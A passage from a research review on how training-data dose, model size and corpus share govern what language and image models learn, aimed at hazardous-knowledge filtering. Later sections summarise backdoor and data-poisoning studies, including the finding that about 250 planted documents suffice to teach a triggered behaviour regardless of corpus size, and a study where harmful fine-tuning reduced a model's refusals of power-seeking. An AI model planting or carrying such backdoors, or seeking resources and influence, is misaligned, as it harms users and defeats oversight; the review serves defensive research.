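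A developer who required that hazardous documents leave no detectable trace in the loss would have to remove every one of them, since even one document leaves a trace. Testing for verbatim recall is too lenient, because a model can know a fact without being able to recite any document that states it.

### What counts as one exposure

The definition of an exposure treats every occurrence of a fact alike, but these experiments show that some occurrences teach far more than others.

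Exact copies mostly teach wording. Allen-Zhu and Li report that when a fact always appears in the same sentences, a model memorises them but can almost never use the fact to answer a question, even after further training on similar questions about other people. Varying the wording solves this and takes up no extra capacity. Wei and colleagues replaced the exact copies of their biographies with paraphrases, with more mixed results. Given the rest of a biography, the model with 8 billion parameters chose the missing detail 89% of the time, compared with 100% after exact copies. Given only the name, it did better after paraphrases, provided there were many of them. But the model with 1 billion parameters couldn't produce the details at all after paraphrases. A hundred copies of one web page are thus probably less dangerous than a hundred separate explanations, at least in a model large enough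 to connect the explanations.

Near-duplicates fall somewhere in between, and there is little evidence on them. Banaei and colleagues inserted some papers as LaTeX, the markup language scientists write them in, then measured the loss on text extracted from the PDF of the same paper. The effect was 0.35 times as large as on the LaTeX version (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.53). This analysis was exploratory, covered 271 pairs, and looked only at the loss.

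In small models, seeing a fact in one language has very little effect on answers in another. For English and Arabic, Gaber and colleagues estimated that an exposure in the other language had 0.9% of the effect of an exposure in the language of the answer, averaged over both directions. This is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate was 5.9% for a model with 7 billion parameters. Even an effect of that size can matter when one language dominates the corpus. If a fact is 100 times as common in English as in Arabic, the English text has about six times as much effect on answers in Arabic as the Arabic text does. If a filter misses 100 documents in Arabic, they may have only as much effect on answers in English as a few English documents, but they would have their full effect on answers in Arabic.

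The format of the text can also limit what a model gets from it. Wei and colleagues planted reasoning puzzles as multiple-choice questions, then tested the same puzzles as sentences with a blank to fill. Accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. They also planted paraphrased questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and the models still scored no better than guessing on the originals. (This second result may say more about the models than about paraphrase. Without any planted text, the larger model scored only 28% on the exam after 100 billion tokens, barely better than guessing.)

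Training on text that doesn't contain a fact can have an effect that looks like exposure to it. About 90% of the tokens that Banaei and colleagues inserted were from scientific papers, and other papers that neither model had seen gained about 0.042 nats per token, nearly twice the 0.023 that a paper gained from its own insertion. Some of the shift may reflect familiarity with the style of scientific papers. An experimenter who compared the two models' losses without held-out partners would have attributed the whole shift to exposure.

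The timing of exposure also matters. In Wei and colleagues' models with 1 billion parameters, texts planted only in the first quarter of training left no memory in the finished model, while texts planted only in the last quarter left more than the same number spread evenly. In Banaei and colleagues' run, documents inserted in the first sixth kept at most 21% of their peak effect. Yet early and late documents ended up with about the same effect, because the size of each training adjustment shrank to zero over the run, giving late documents a smaller initial effect. In Wei and colleagues' runs, it shrank only to a tenth of its peak, which may explain the difference. The later training that turned OLMo 2 into an assistant left 89% of the average effect.

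The table sets out the main results. "Exposures" means varied wording, and "copies" means identical text.

| Study | Model size (parameters) | Corpus | Dose per item | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 1 million to 500 million | Biographies only | 100 exposures | About 1 bit stored per parameter |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 1 million to 500 million | Biographies only | 1,000 exposures | About 2 bits stored per parameter |
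| Gu and colleagues | 70 million | 512 billion tokens, 20% biographies | About 3,000 exposures | Near-zero recall |
| Gu and colleagues | 410 million | 32 billion tokens, 40% biographies | About 100 exposures | 80% recall |
| Gaber and colleagues | 360 million | About 7.2 billion tokens of web text | 0 to 1,000 exposures | Accuracy rises from 34% to about 96%, mostly by 300 exposures |
| Banaei and colleagues | 1 billion | 50 billion tokens, after 4 trillion | 1 copy | Log-probability up 0.022 nats per token |
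| Banaei and colleagues | 1 billion | 50 billion tokens, after 4 trillion | 32 copies | Log-probability up 0.726 nats per token |
| Wei and colleagues | 8 billion | 100 billion tokens of web text | 4 copies | Lower loss, no verbatim recall |
| Wei and colleagues | 8 billion | 100 billion tokens of web text | 16 copies | Verbatim recall begins; missing details filled in almost perfectly from the rest of a biography |

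## Why thresholds arise and how they move with model size

Some models learned planted facts within a few hundred exposures, while others learned almost nothing after thousands. To predict which result applies to a model before training it, a developer needs a theory of why models fail to learn rare text. Researchers have proposed three: that facts compete for limited capacity, that a model forgets a fact before meeting it again, and that models learn in discrete units, the most common first. All three imply that larger models learn rarer things, but their predictions differ on whether a small model could catch up by training longer.

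### Competition for capacity

Gu and colleagues treat a fully trained model as a store with a fixed capacity of *M* bits, filled with the information that lowers the average loss most per bit. A model with enough capacity for a set of biographies can therefore store none of them if other information lowers the loss more for the space it takes.

The theory starts from the usual finding that loss on web text falls as a power law when capacity grows:

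$$L_{\text{web}}(M) = C + A\,M^{-\alpha}$$

Here *C* is the loss that no amount of capacity removes, and *A* and *α* are constants fitted to data. The derivative shows how much one more bit of capacity lowers this loss:

$$-\frac{dL_{\text{web}}}{dM} = \frac{\alpha A}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

An extra bit is worth less to a large model than to a small one, because the large model has already learned the more useful patterns.

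Now take a fact that matters for a fraction *f* of all the predictions in the corpus. Storing one bit of information about it lowers the loss on each of those predictions by one bit, and so lowers the average loss by *f*. Storing the fact is worthwhile only if this beats the return from web text:

$$f > \frac{\alpha A}{M^{\alpha+1}} \quad\text{so}\quad f_{\text{threshold}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

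Allen-Zhu and Li found that capacity is proportional to the number of parameters, so the same law holds with *M* as the parameter count. The law omits a small correction for the share of the corpus that the facts take up. Because a single fact contains only a few bits, the theory predicts that it goes from not worth storing to fully stored in a step, over a tiny range of model sizes.

To test the exponent, Gu and colleagues added 10,000 biographies to the corpus, of which they made up 1%, and split them into 100 groups of decreasing frequency. For each model size, they recorded the frequency of the most common group on which accuracy was below 80%. This threshold frequency was proportional to model size to the power of −1.152. They separately fitted the loss on web text and got *α* = 0.283, which predicts a power of −1.283. The two exponents are close, considering they come from different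 measurements.

With these exponents, ten times the parameters lowers the threshold by a factor of about 14 to 19. If a model with a billion parameters can just learn facts that appear once in 10 million tokens, a model with 10 billion could learn facts that appear once in 140 to 190 million. If a filter with 99% recall reduces a hazardous fact to exactly the smaller model's threshold, reducing it to the larger model's threshold would require 99.93% to 99.95% recall.

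Developers usually train larger models on more text, which makes the change look smaller as a count. If the corpus also grows tenfold, the total number of exposures the larger model needs falls only by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9, but the residual grows tenfold too.

The best evidence for a sharp threshold comes from runs in which Gu and colleagues trained 410-million-parameter models after discarding some biographies and keeping the rest at 20% of the corpus. With 720,000 people, the model recalled 40% of the details. With 800,000, it recalled 1.2%, although each person appeared only 10% less often. But these biographies were all alike, and Gu and colleagues expect a less visible jump in real text, where some facts are harder to learn than others.

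They also looked for the power law in models that other developers had trained on real text. They tested the models on PopQA, using Wikipedia page views in place of counts. For each model, they found the lowest popularity above which it answered 60% of the questions correctly. This threshold generally fell along a straight line on logarithmic scales as model size increased within the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, although the slope differed between families. A line fitted to 30 models from these families and Llama 3 also came close to the thresholds of the OLMo models, which the fit excluded.

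However, the line gives only rough estimates. Gu and colleagues used it in reverse to estimate the size of GPT-4, which OpenAI has not published, and got 514 billion parameters, with a 95% confidence interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion. The method would also find a threshold in any model that does worse on obscure questions, whether its accuracy falls gradually or all at once. The PopQA results therefore support the claim that thresholds fall as models get larger, but they don't show that the thresholds are sharp.

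The derivation also assumes that the facts share no information with the rest of the corpus, but hazardous text shares a great deal with ordinary biology and chemistry. A model can learn part of what it needs to predict a hazardous passage from text that the filter leaves in, so the real threshold may be lower than the theory implies.

### Forgetting between encounters

The capacity theory describes a finished model and doesn't cover what happens during training. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked individual facts from one training update to the next. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo models from saved checkpoints, inserted passages about invented subjects such as a government of Mars, and measured the probability the models assigned to key phrases. In one condition, they inserted each passage ten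 times, 100 updates apart. The log-probability jumped after each insertion and then fell, but not all the way back, so the gains accumulated.

The share of the gain that remained fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates. Extending the line gives the number of updates after which none of the gain would remain. If a fact's appearances are further apart than that, the model would lose the whole gain before seeing the fact again, and no amount of training would teach it. Chang and colleagues call this maximum interval the "learnability threshold".

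Forgetting can create a threshold even if some of each gain survives. Suppose each exposure adds *g* to the log-probability of the right answer, and a fraction *s* of the total survives until the next exposure. After many exposures the total levels off at

$$g + gs + gs^2 + \ldots = \frac{g}{1-s}$$

Suppose each exposure to a fact adds *g* to what the model has learned about it. If 90% of the total survives until the next exposure, the ceiling is 10*g*. For a second fact, of which only half survives, the ceiling is 2*g*. If the model needs 5*g* to give the right answer, it learns the first fact after seven exposures and never learns the second.

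Nobody has observed such a ceiling in pretraining. Chang and colleagues extrapolated their threshold, and they note that the true one probably differs between facts, depending, for example, on how many related facts are in the corpus. Banaei and colleagues measured steady growth up to 32 copies, which suggests that a model with a billion parameters has either a high ceiling or none.

How fast a model forgets depends on how developers run the training. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Octen-WebGR*, trained open Qwen3 models to name the web page that a search query leads to, so each query-page pair worked rather like a planted fact. The learning rate sets the size of each update, and how much a model forgot depended on the sum of the learning rates over all the updates after it saw the pair. Developers usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of a run, so forgetting nearly stops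 and the model keeps more of what it reads late. In one round of training, the model ranked the right page first for 45% of the pairs it saw during this final reduction and 30% of those it saw earlier. The next round, which had a much longer reduction, showed no such difference.

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) connected forgetting to capacity. They trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens, and inserted examples of two invented puzzles at frequencies from about 1,000 per batch (the text a model processes in one update) to one in every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer puzzles, and they did more than memorise them, because they solved examples they had not trained on.

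Huang and colleagues then kept the overall frequency the same and changed only the spacing, from one example in every batch to 100 examples in every hundredth batch. Short gaps made almost no difference, but long ones left the models worse at the puzzle. Competition for capacity alone can't explain this, because the puzzle was equally common in every run.

Huang and colleagues attribute the failure of small models to interference, in which updates from ordinary text change the parameters the puzzle needs and undo the progress before the next example arrives. To test this, they took the neurons most involved in one puzzle and measured the cosine similarity between updates from ordinary text and the direction that would help on the puzzle (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). It averaged 0.10 in the model with 20 million parameters and varied widely from batch to batch.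 In the model with a billion parameters, it averaged almost exactly zero. Once a large model has learned the common patterns well, they cause only weak updates, which don't disturb rare patterns.

In the simplified mathematical version of their theory, a model keeps a rare pattern only if its frequency multiplied by its importance exceeds the same product for the least valuable common pattern the model has room for. Gu and colleagues derived essentially the same rule, so the two theories may describe the same process, in which a shortage of capacity causes the model to lose rare patterns by forgetting them.

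### Skills as discrete units

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model's knowledge consists of indivisible units, called quanta. A unit might be a fact or a simple skill, such as continuing a numbered list. The model has either learned a unit or not, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. The paper assumes that the *k*-th most common unit is useful with frequency proportional to 1/*k*^(*α*+1). Average loss then falls smoothly as a power law, even though the model learns each unit all at once.

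Suppose each unit takes up *c* parameters. A model with *N* parameters can then learn *N*/*c* units, and the rarest of them has a frequency of

$$p_{\text{rarest}} \propto \left(\frac{c}{N}\right)^{\alpha+1}$$

This is the same law that Gu and colleagues derived, but the agreement isn't independent confirmation, because both theories reproduce the same power law for loss. How much the threshold falls as models grow depends on *α*. Michaud and colleagues measured an *α* of only 0.083 in the Pythia models, and with that value ten times the parameters would lower the threshold by a factor of about 12 rather than 19.

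In their theory, data also limits what a model can learn. A model needs at least *τ* examples of a unit to learn it, so in a corpus of *D* examples the threshold frequency is *τ*/*D*. Suppose a model needs 300 examples and has enough parameters for any unit that appears at least once per 100 million tokens. After 10 billion tokens, it has learned the units that appear at least once per 33 million tokens. After 30 billion tokens, it has learned every unit it has parameters for, and further training adds no more.

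The theory works well on an artificial task that Michaud and colleagues built to fit it. They trained small networks on 500 puzzles that appeared with different frequencies. The networks learned each puzzle suddenly, but at different times, while the average loss fell smoothly. The evidence from language models is much weaker. In Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, the loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes instead of dropping once. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions depend on several units, but they admit that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They also tried to find the units by grouping 10,000 predictions that seemed to rely on the same parameters. Group size fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.08, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

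If the theory is right, a hazardous capability that needs one unit, or several of about the same frequency, would appear suddenly as the dose rises. A capability that needs many units of very different frequencies would improve gradually, with no safe threshold for the capability as a whole.

The theory also seems to underestimate the benefits of longer training. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts the effect of parameter count, but that loss usually falls faster with training steps than predicted. The paper's alternative, the Domino model, accounts for adaptive optimisers, which adjust the update size separately for each parameter. In that model, a unit ten times further down the list takes ten times as long to reach, compared with 19 times as long in the original theory with *α* = 0.283.

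### How many fewer exposures a larger model needs

Xu and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of model size with exposure. They showed each query-page pair exactly twice to models of five sizes and measured how much this raised the log-probability of the right page. With 8 million pages, the gain was 1.5 nats for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 3.7 nats for the one with 4 billion, and 5.5 nats for the one with 14 billion. With 32 million pages, the smallest model ranked the right page first 67% of the time after 16 exposures per pair, while the largest reached 64% after two. A 23-fold increase in parameters therefore raised accuracy slightly less than an eightfold increase in exposures did.

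Chang and colleagues also found that a model with 7 billion parameters learned more from each exposure than a model with 1 billion. A model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens learned no more from each exposure than one trained on 170 billion, so the larger model's advantage seems to come from its size rather than from earlier training.

Wei and colleagues found that eight times the parameters had about the same effect as four times the copies. Their comparison and the one by Xu and colleagues both imply that ten times the parameters reduces the exposures needed by a factor of four or five, much less than the factor of 14 to 19 from Gu and colleagues. The estimates may differ because Gu and colleagues looked for the frequency at which small models stop learning, while the other two groups compared larger models that were all learning to some degree. Each of the lower estimates also comes from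 a single pair of model sizes. Until someone measures thresholds directly in large models, any reduction from fourfold to nineteenfold is plausible.

Extra exposures are also a poor substitute for size when a user phrases a question in a new way. On queries that Xu and colleagues held back from training, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 17.9% to 14.5% as exposures rose from two to 16, while the largest model scored 22.1% after only two. The decline came from repeating the same two queries for each page. In a separate test on pages with many known queries, training on 16 different queries gave 30.6% accuracy on new ones, compared with 18.6% for two queries repeated eight times each. All of these results come from training finished models further on a narrow task, so the exact ratios may not carry over to pretraining.

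*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on questions that ranged from easy to extremely obscure. Scores rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size, and newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the total number of parameters predicted knowledge better than the number used per token. A developer scaling a threshold to such a model should therefore use the total.

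Li removed questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong, so this filtering causes part of the rise with size. Larger models also tend to train on more text, which makes it hard to separate the effect of size from the effect of exposure.

Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, also report a minimum "dose" that falls with model size. They studied models that train on one subject first and a different one later. The early subject can leave a model permanently worse at the later one. Their dose is the share of updates that must come from the later subject to repair most of the damage, not a number of exposures to a fact. In small text classifiers, it ranged from almost nothing for the largest to 20–30% for the smallest. Language models with 100 million, 500 million and a billion parameters all stayed worse at English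 after starting on code, mathematics, German or Finnish, though the larger ones also had more text to learn. These results therefore give little support to the idea that larger models need fewer exposures. They do give a reason to doubt that late text always has the most effect, which is what forgetting alone would suggest.

### Whether longer training rescues a rare fact

The theories make different predictions about a developer who keeps the same mixture of text but trains on more of it.

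| Theory | Why a model fails to learn a rare fact | Effect of training longer on the same mixture | Effect of bunching the same exposures together, with longer gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition for capacity | Other text lowers the loss more per bit stored | None, once training is complete | None |
| Forgetting | Gains fade before the next encounter | Helps only if enough of each gain survives the interval | Makes learning harder |
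| Discrete units | Too few examples or too few parameters | Helps until the parameters run out | None |

If longer training helps, the count of exposures matters. If it doesn't, only their share of the corpus does.

In small models, neither the number of exposures nor the mixing ratio fully determines what is learned. Gu and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the training times of their 70-million-parameter models. It implies that halving the mixing ratio from 0.6 to 0.3 makes the required training about 12 times as long. If only the number of exposures mattered, training would need to be twice as long, so the number needed per person rose about sixfold. With much longer training, the models did learn the biographies at a ratio of 0.3, but not at 0.2.

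Huang and colleagues argue that small models would miss some rare tasks even with unlimited data. They extrapolate the usual power laws for loss to infinite training, but acknowledge that those laws may not hold there. In their artificial tasks, training up to ten times longer brought no improvement. They did not test language models trained far longer than usual for their size, which would be the most informative case.

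Xu and colleagues found the opposite in a setting where capacity was plentiful. Their smallest model kept improving through all 16 exposures and ended with only 0.69 bits stored per parameter, well below the 2 bits that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. Xu and colleagues also compared training sets of 8 million and 32 million pages, using pairs followed by equal amounts of training. The models retained no less about each pair with the larger set, so the forgetting came from later updates rather than from other pages using up capacity.

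The evidence on batch size also conflicts. A larger batch means fewer updates between two encounters with a fact, so it should reduce forgetting. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, the interval, measured in tokens, after which a gain would vanish became dozens of times shorter. Gu and colleagues varied the batch only between 256 and 1,024 and saw little change, which they took as evidence that what matters is frequency per token. Their range may have been too narrow to reveal the effect.

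These results may be compatible if longer training helps only while the model has capacity to spare. The models that Gu and colleagues trained were tiny compared with the web text they had to learn, so learning almost any other pattern reduced the loss more than memorizing a biography. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters has already learned most of the common patterns and is probably closer to the situation that Xu and colleagues studied. This is a conjecture, since nobody has run the same experiment at both scales. For large models, the cautious assumption is that longer training helps and that every additional exposure contributes to learning.

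Developers also need to be careful when testing a filter on a small model. Gu and colleagues warn that a small model's performance in a narrow domain may reveal almost nothing about a larger model's. If a 400-million-parameter test model learns nothing from the residual, their exponents imply that a 40-billion-parameter model could learn from text 200 to 370 times rarer. Wei and colleagues' lower estimate still implies a factor of about 20. The larger model would also learn more from an unfiltered corpus, so the gap between filtered and unfiltered models could widen with size even as the residual becomes more dangerous.

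## Styles and behaviours: does the count or the share matter?

If the developer of the imaginary corpus trains on ten times as much of the same mixture, the residual grows tenfold but stays the same share of the text. Experiments on behaviours come closest to showing whether the larger residual is more dangerous, because a harmless behaviour, such as switching language, is safe to plant and easy to measure. The two most relevant experiments seem to contradict each other. In one, a fixed number of documents was enough to teach the behaviour whatever the size of the corpus, while in the other only the share mattered.

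### Behaviours tied to a trigger

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its prompt contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents in training data to teach models to respond to a trigger with gibberish. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and about 20 training tokens per parameter, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. No model reliably learned the behaviour from 100 planted documents, but all of them did from 250, which made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest model's.

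This comparison alone doesn't show that the amount of other text is irrelevant, because the larger models were also trained on more text. Larger models learn more from each exposure, which could have cancelled out the dilution. But Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. Anthropic, which took part in the study, published charts of these runs. In them, the gibberish appears after roughly 150 to 250 planted documents in the 600-million-parameter model and after 100 to 200 in the 2-billion-parameter model. The fourfold change in corpus size made no consistent difference in either model.

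They found the same pattern with a second behaviour, switching from English to German. They resumed pretraining a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the share of planted examples from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended on how many planted examples the model had seen so far, and hardly at all on how much other text came between them. But the model needed more examples when they were packed densely into the same batches, perhaps because it has to make a certain number of separate updates. When training continued on clean text alone, the behaviour slowly faded, as the forgetting theory predicts.

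The finding that the count matters applies much more widely than the number 250. *SilentCall* (2026), a fine-tuning study, also found that the count mattered and the share didn't, but it put the threshold at about 750 to 1,000 examples. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a more complex behaviour appeared on about 20% of prompts when planted text made up 0.1% of the corpus, and on at most 1.4% when it made up 0.01% or less.

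### The imitation threshold in image models

In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) asked a similar question about copyright and privacy a year before Souly and colleagues. They defined the imitation threshold as the number of training images of a person or an artist's work at which a model begins to produce recognisable imitations. They studied finished versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, rather than planting images in the training data. Their sample included two groups of artists and two of public figures, with 400 names in each group. They counted the training images for each name, scored the model's imitations, and used an algorithm to find the count at which the scores jumped.

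The thresholds ranged from 112 images for classical artists to 364 for celebrities in the versions trained on 2.3 billion images, and from 185 to 527 in a version trained on 5.85 billion. Each group's threshold was 1.2 to 1.7 times as high with the larger dataset, which had 2.5 times as many images. The thresholds would have stayed the same if only the count mattered, and risen 2.5-fold if only the share did. Both could matter, but the versions also used different text encoders (the component that turns a prompt into numbers), and Verma and colleagues attribute the difference in thresholds to the encoders.

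The study has the usual weaknesses of counts from natural data. For example, the actress Thandiwe Newton seemed to be an exception to the threshold, with only 172 images, until Verma and colleagues found another 12,177 under the spelling "Thandie". They also had to assume that the model learns equally well from every image of a person, although people who mostly appeared in group photographs were harder to imitate.

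### General tendencies

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) studied how often image models produce violent, sexual or otherwise unsafe pictures, a tendency that no single phrase triggers. They used a factorial design, varying the share of unsafe images and the size of the corpus so that each could change while the other stayed fixed. Every model had 1.2 billion parameters and trained for 100,000 updates of 256 images each. They then gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them meant to elicit something unsafe, and used a classifier to judge the results.

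The table shows what Friedrich and colleagues found. Each model processed 25.6 million images in total, so the number of exposures follows from the share of unsafe images. The researchers duplicated unsafe images to reach shares of 5% and 9.6% in the large corpus.

| Corpus size | Distinct unsafe images | Unsafe share | Unsafe exposures | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8 million | 0 | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
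| 7.9 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 310,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.2 million | 96,000 | 5% | 1.3 million | 25.5% |
| 8.6 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 2.5 million | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 2.5 million | 26.2% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 310,000 | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 310,000 | 23.5% |

Friedrich and colleagues conclude that, for a fixed amount of training, the rate of unsafe outputs depends on the share of unsafe images in the corpus, not the count. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe outputs in a corpus of 7.9 million and 26.2% in a corpus of 1 million. When the share stayed at 1.2%, a corpus with an eighth as many unsafe images gave nearly the same result as the full corpus. The smallest corpus did worse, which they attribute to its lack of variety.

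However, they count the unsafe images in the corpus, not the model's exposures to them. For the same number of updates, a model sees each image more often when the corpus is smaller, about 26 times in the corpus of 1 million compared with three times in the corpus of 7.9 million. In every row of the table, the number of exposures is the share multiplied by 25.6 million. The table is therefore equally good evidence that the number of exposures matters and that the share matters, as Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge.

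They trained one more model, with a share of 0.6% and twice as many updates, to separate the effects of count and share. Its rate of unsafe outputs was 18.4% after 100,000 updates and 18.8% after 200,000, so doubling the exposures changed little. After 200,000 updates, it had seen unsafe images 310,000 times, as often as the model with a share of 1.2% had after 100,000. That model's rate on the same prompts was 20.0%, so with equal exposures, the higher share led to slightly more unsafe outputs.

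This is the best evidence that the share matters, and it is weak. The gap is 1.2 percentage points, each figure has a standard error of about 0.6 points, and there was only one run at 0.6%. Longer training also lowers the background rate. In the model that saw no unsafe images, the rate fell from 33.5% after 25,000 updates to 15.6% after 100,000, when its run ended. If the background rate kept falling after that, the fall could have hidden a rise caused by the extra exposures.

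### The floor at zero dose

Even with no unsafe images in training, 16.6% of outputs were unsafe. Perfect filtering of the original corpus would therefore lower the rate by only about a fifth, from 20.6% to 16.6%. Unsafe images that the filter missed could explain some of the remaining unsafe outputs, but a majority of three other classifiers flagged only 1% of the images it had let through. Removing every image that any of the four classifiers flagged lowered the rate to 13.6%. Replacing the original corpus's synthetic images with filtered photographs from the web raised the rate to 23.1%.

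Friedrich and colleagues think the model assembles unsafe pictures from parts that are safe on their own. A language model could likewise piece together some hazardous knowledge from ordinary chemistry and biology.

The floor also depends on what the tester asks for. On ordinary prompts, about 1% of outputs were unsafe, whatever the share of unsafe data in training. On prompts meant to elicit unsafe images, the share made the most difference to nudity and sexual content, while hate and self-harm showed no significant trend. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that nudity requires the model to know what something looks like, whereas hate depends more on how a scene is interpreted. If so, filtering works best on the unsafe behaviour that depends most on knowledge.

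### Harmful examples in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning adapts a pretrained model through a much shorter round of training, often with only a few thousand examples. Its doses can't be converted directly into pretraining doses, but the experiments take little enough compute that researchers can test many doses.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share that gave subtly harmful advice. It then measured an unrelated behaviour, how often the model declined chances to gain resources or influence for itself. The table shows how far this rate fell, in percentage points, compared with a model fine-tuned only on correct advice.

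| Harmful share | Fall with reasoning off | Fall with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5 | 0 |
| 50% | 15 | 1 |
| 75% | 30 | 1 |
| 90% | 36 | 9 |
| 100% | 43 | 12 |

With reasoning on, there seems to be a threshold somewhere above 75%, but with reasoning off, the same models changed steadily as the share rose. A dose can therefore look safe only because of how the model was tested. Kaplan kept the total number of examples fixed, so the share and the count rose together, and we can't tell from this experiment which one mattered.

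The same is true of an earlier study of model size. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy et al., 2024) fine-tuned 24 models on 5,000 examples, at most 2% of them harmful. Larger models generally learned more of the harmful behaviour from the same data, but the Gemma 2 family showed the opposite.

In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the number and the share of harmful examples separately. They fine-tuned models on 50, 100 or 200 examples, of which 0% to 100% complied with harmful requests, and computed a score from the changes in the models' parameters. The harmful share alone explained 92% to 97% of the variation in the score, while the number of harmful examples alone explained 61% to 76%.

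The design favours the share in two ways, so this result supports it less clearly than it appears to. First, every run lasted 100 updates, so smaller datasets were repeated more often, and the share again determined how many harmful examples the model saw, counting repeats. Second, the score compares each model's parameter changes with those from purely harmful and purely harmless training, then takes the harmful part as a fraction of the total. This score will tend to rise with the harmful share of the data, however the model responds to requests for help.

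### Why the results differ

Much of the contradiction disappears if "count" means the number of exposures in both experiments. Souly and colleagues changed the amount of other text around a fixed number of exposures, while Friedrich and colleagues mostly changed how many different images supplied the exposures. Only the run at 0.6% conflicts with the idea that the count alone matters, and competing text is the most plausible explanation for that remaining difference.

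Suppose that, in some context, the training data shows the behaviour *n*₁ times and shows something else *n*₂ times. A model that has learned the context perfectly will reproduce the behaviour with probability

$$P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{context}) = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

If the context is a trigger that occurs only in planted documents, *n*₂ is zero and the probability is 100%, however large the rest of the corpus is. The number of planted documents then matters only because the model needs enough of them to learn the association. If the behaviour has no trigger, nearly the whole corpus counts towards *n*₂. The largest corpus that Souly and colleagues used was as long as about 150 million planted documents. Without a trigger, a perfect model of that corpus would produce gibberish in fewer than two documents per million.

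Fine-tuning experiments support this explanation. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for the name of a bird and received an archaic one. When Michael asked about other subjects, the model answered in a 19th-century manner 8% of the time. After Clarke and colleagues added 20,000 examples in which other users received modern bird names, the rate rose to 72%. The extra examples taught the model to associate the old-fashioned style with the name Michael rather than with questions about birds. Adding general instruction data, which lacks this contrast, had no effect.

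Other text can therefore strengthen a triggered behaviour or leave it unchanged, and it can weaken a behaviour that has no trigger. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model nearly stopped learning a general preference from its fine-tuning data once a quarter of the data came from a source without that preference. They also found that contrast with clean examples can't entirely replace exposure to planted ones. In a similar experiment with 100,000 clean examples, the model needed about 500 planted ones before it learned anything.

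Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a mathematical reason why triggers need so little data. They analysed how strong a trigger must be in a simple classifier as planted examples become rarer. If the classifier can only reweight features it already has, a 100-fold cut in the planted share requires a trigger ten times as strong. If it can learn a new feature, it builds a separate detector for the trigger, and the trigger needs to be only about three times as strong. In both cases, the classifier's behaviour on ordinary inputs barely changes. The share still has some influence in this theory, so the theory explains why dilution is a weak defence but doesn't predict that the required count is exactly constant.

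Training length matters too, even for general effects. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained language models with a share *ε* of corrupted tokens and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. It was roughly

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

but *C* and *a* both changed as training went on, and both were higher in larger models. The same share can therefore do different amounts of damage in different training runs.

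A ceiling could also make two doses look alike. In *No Safe Dose*, a curve fitted to the results reaches half its maximum effect at a share of about 1.2%. The two models at 9.6% were therefore close to the ceiling, and their similar results are weak evidence on whether count or share matters. But the run at 0.6% was on the steep part of the curve. If exposures alone mattered, doubling them should have added about 1.6 points, but it added 0.4. Noise or a falling background could account for that, but a ceiling can't. A ceiling could explain why the models tested by Souly and colleagues ended up with similarly strong backdoors at 250 and 500 documents, but not why the behaviour appeared after a similar number of exposures in corpora of different sizes.

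### Which case hazardous knowledge resembles

Hazardous facts are probably closer to the triggered behaviour. A question about the melting point of gallium is a rare and specific context, and almost every document that answers it gives the same number. Adding a billion pages about football to the corpus does not add conflicting answers. The same should hold for a specific fact about a pathogen, so the number of exposures is a better first guess at the dose than their share of the corpus.

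The experiments with planted biographies showed that facts compete for a model's capacity even when nothing contradicts them. Dilution therefore gives some protection, though probably less in larger models. Friedrich and colleagues found that model size barely affected the general tendency they studied, since tripling the parameters changed the rate of unsafe outputs by less than one point.

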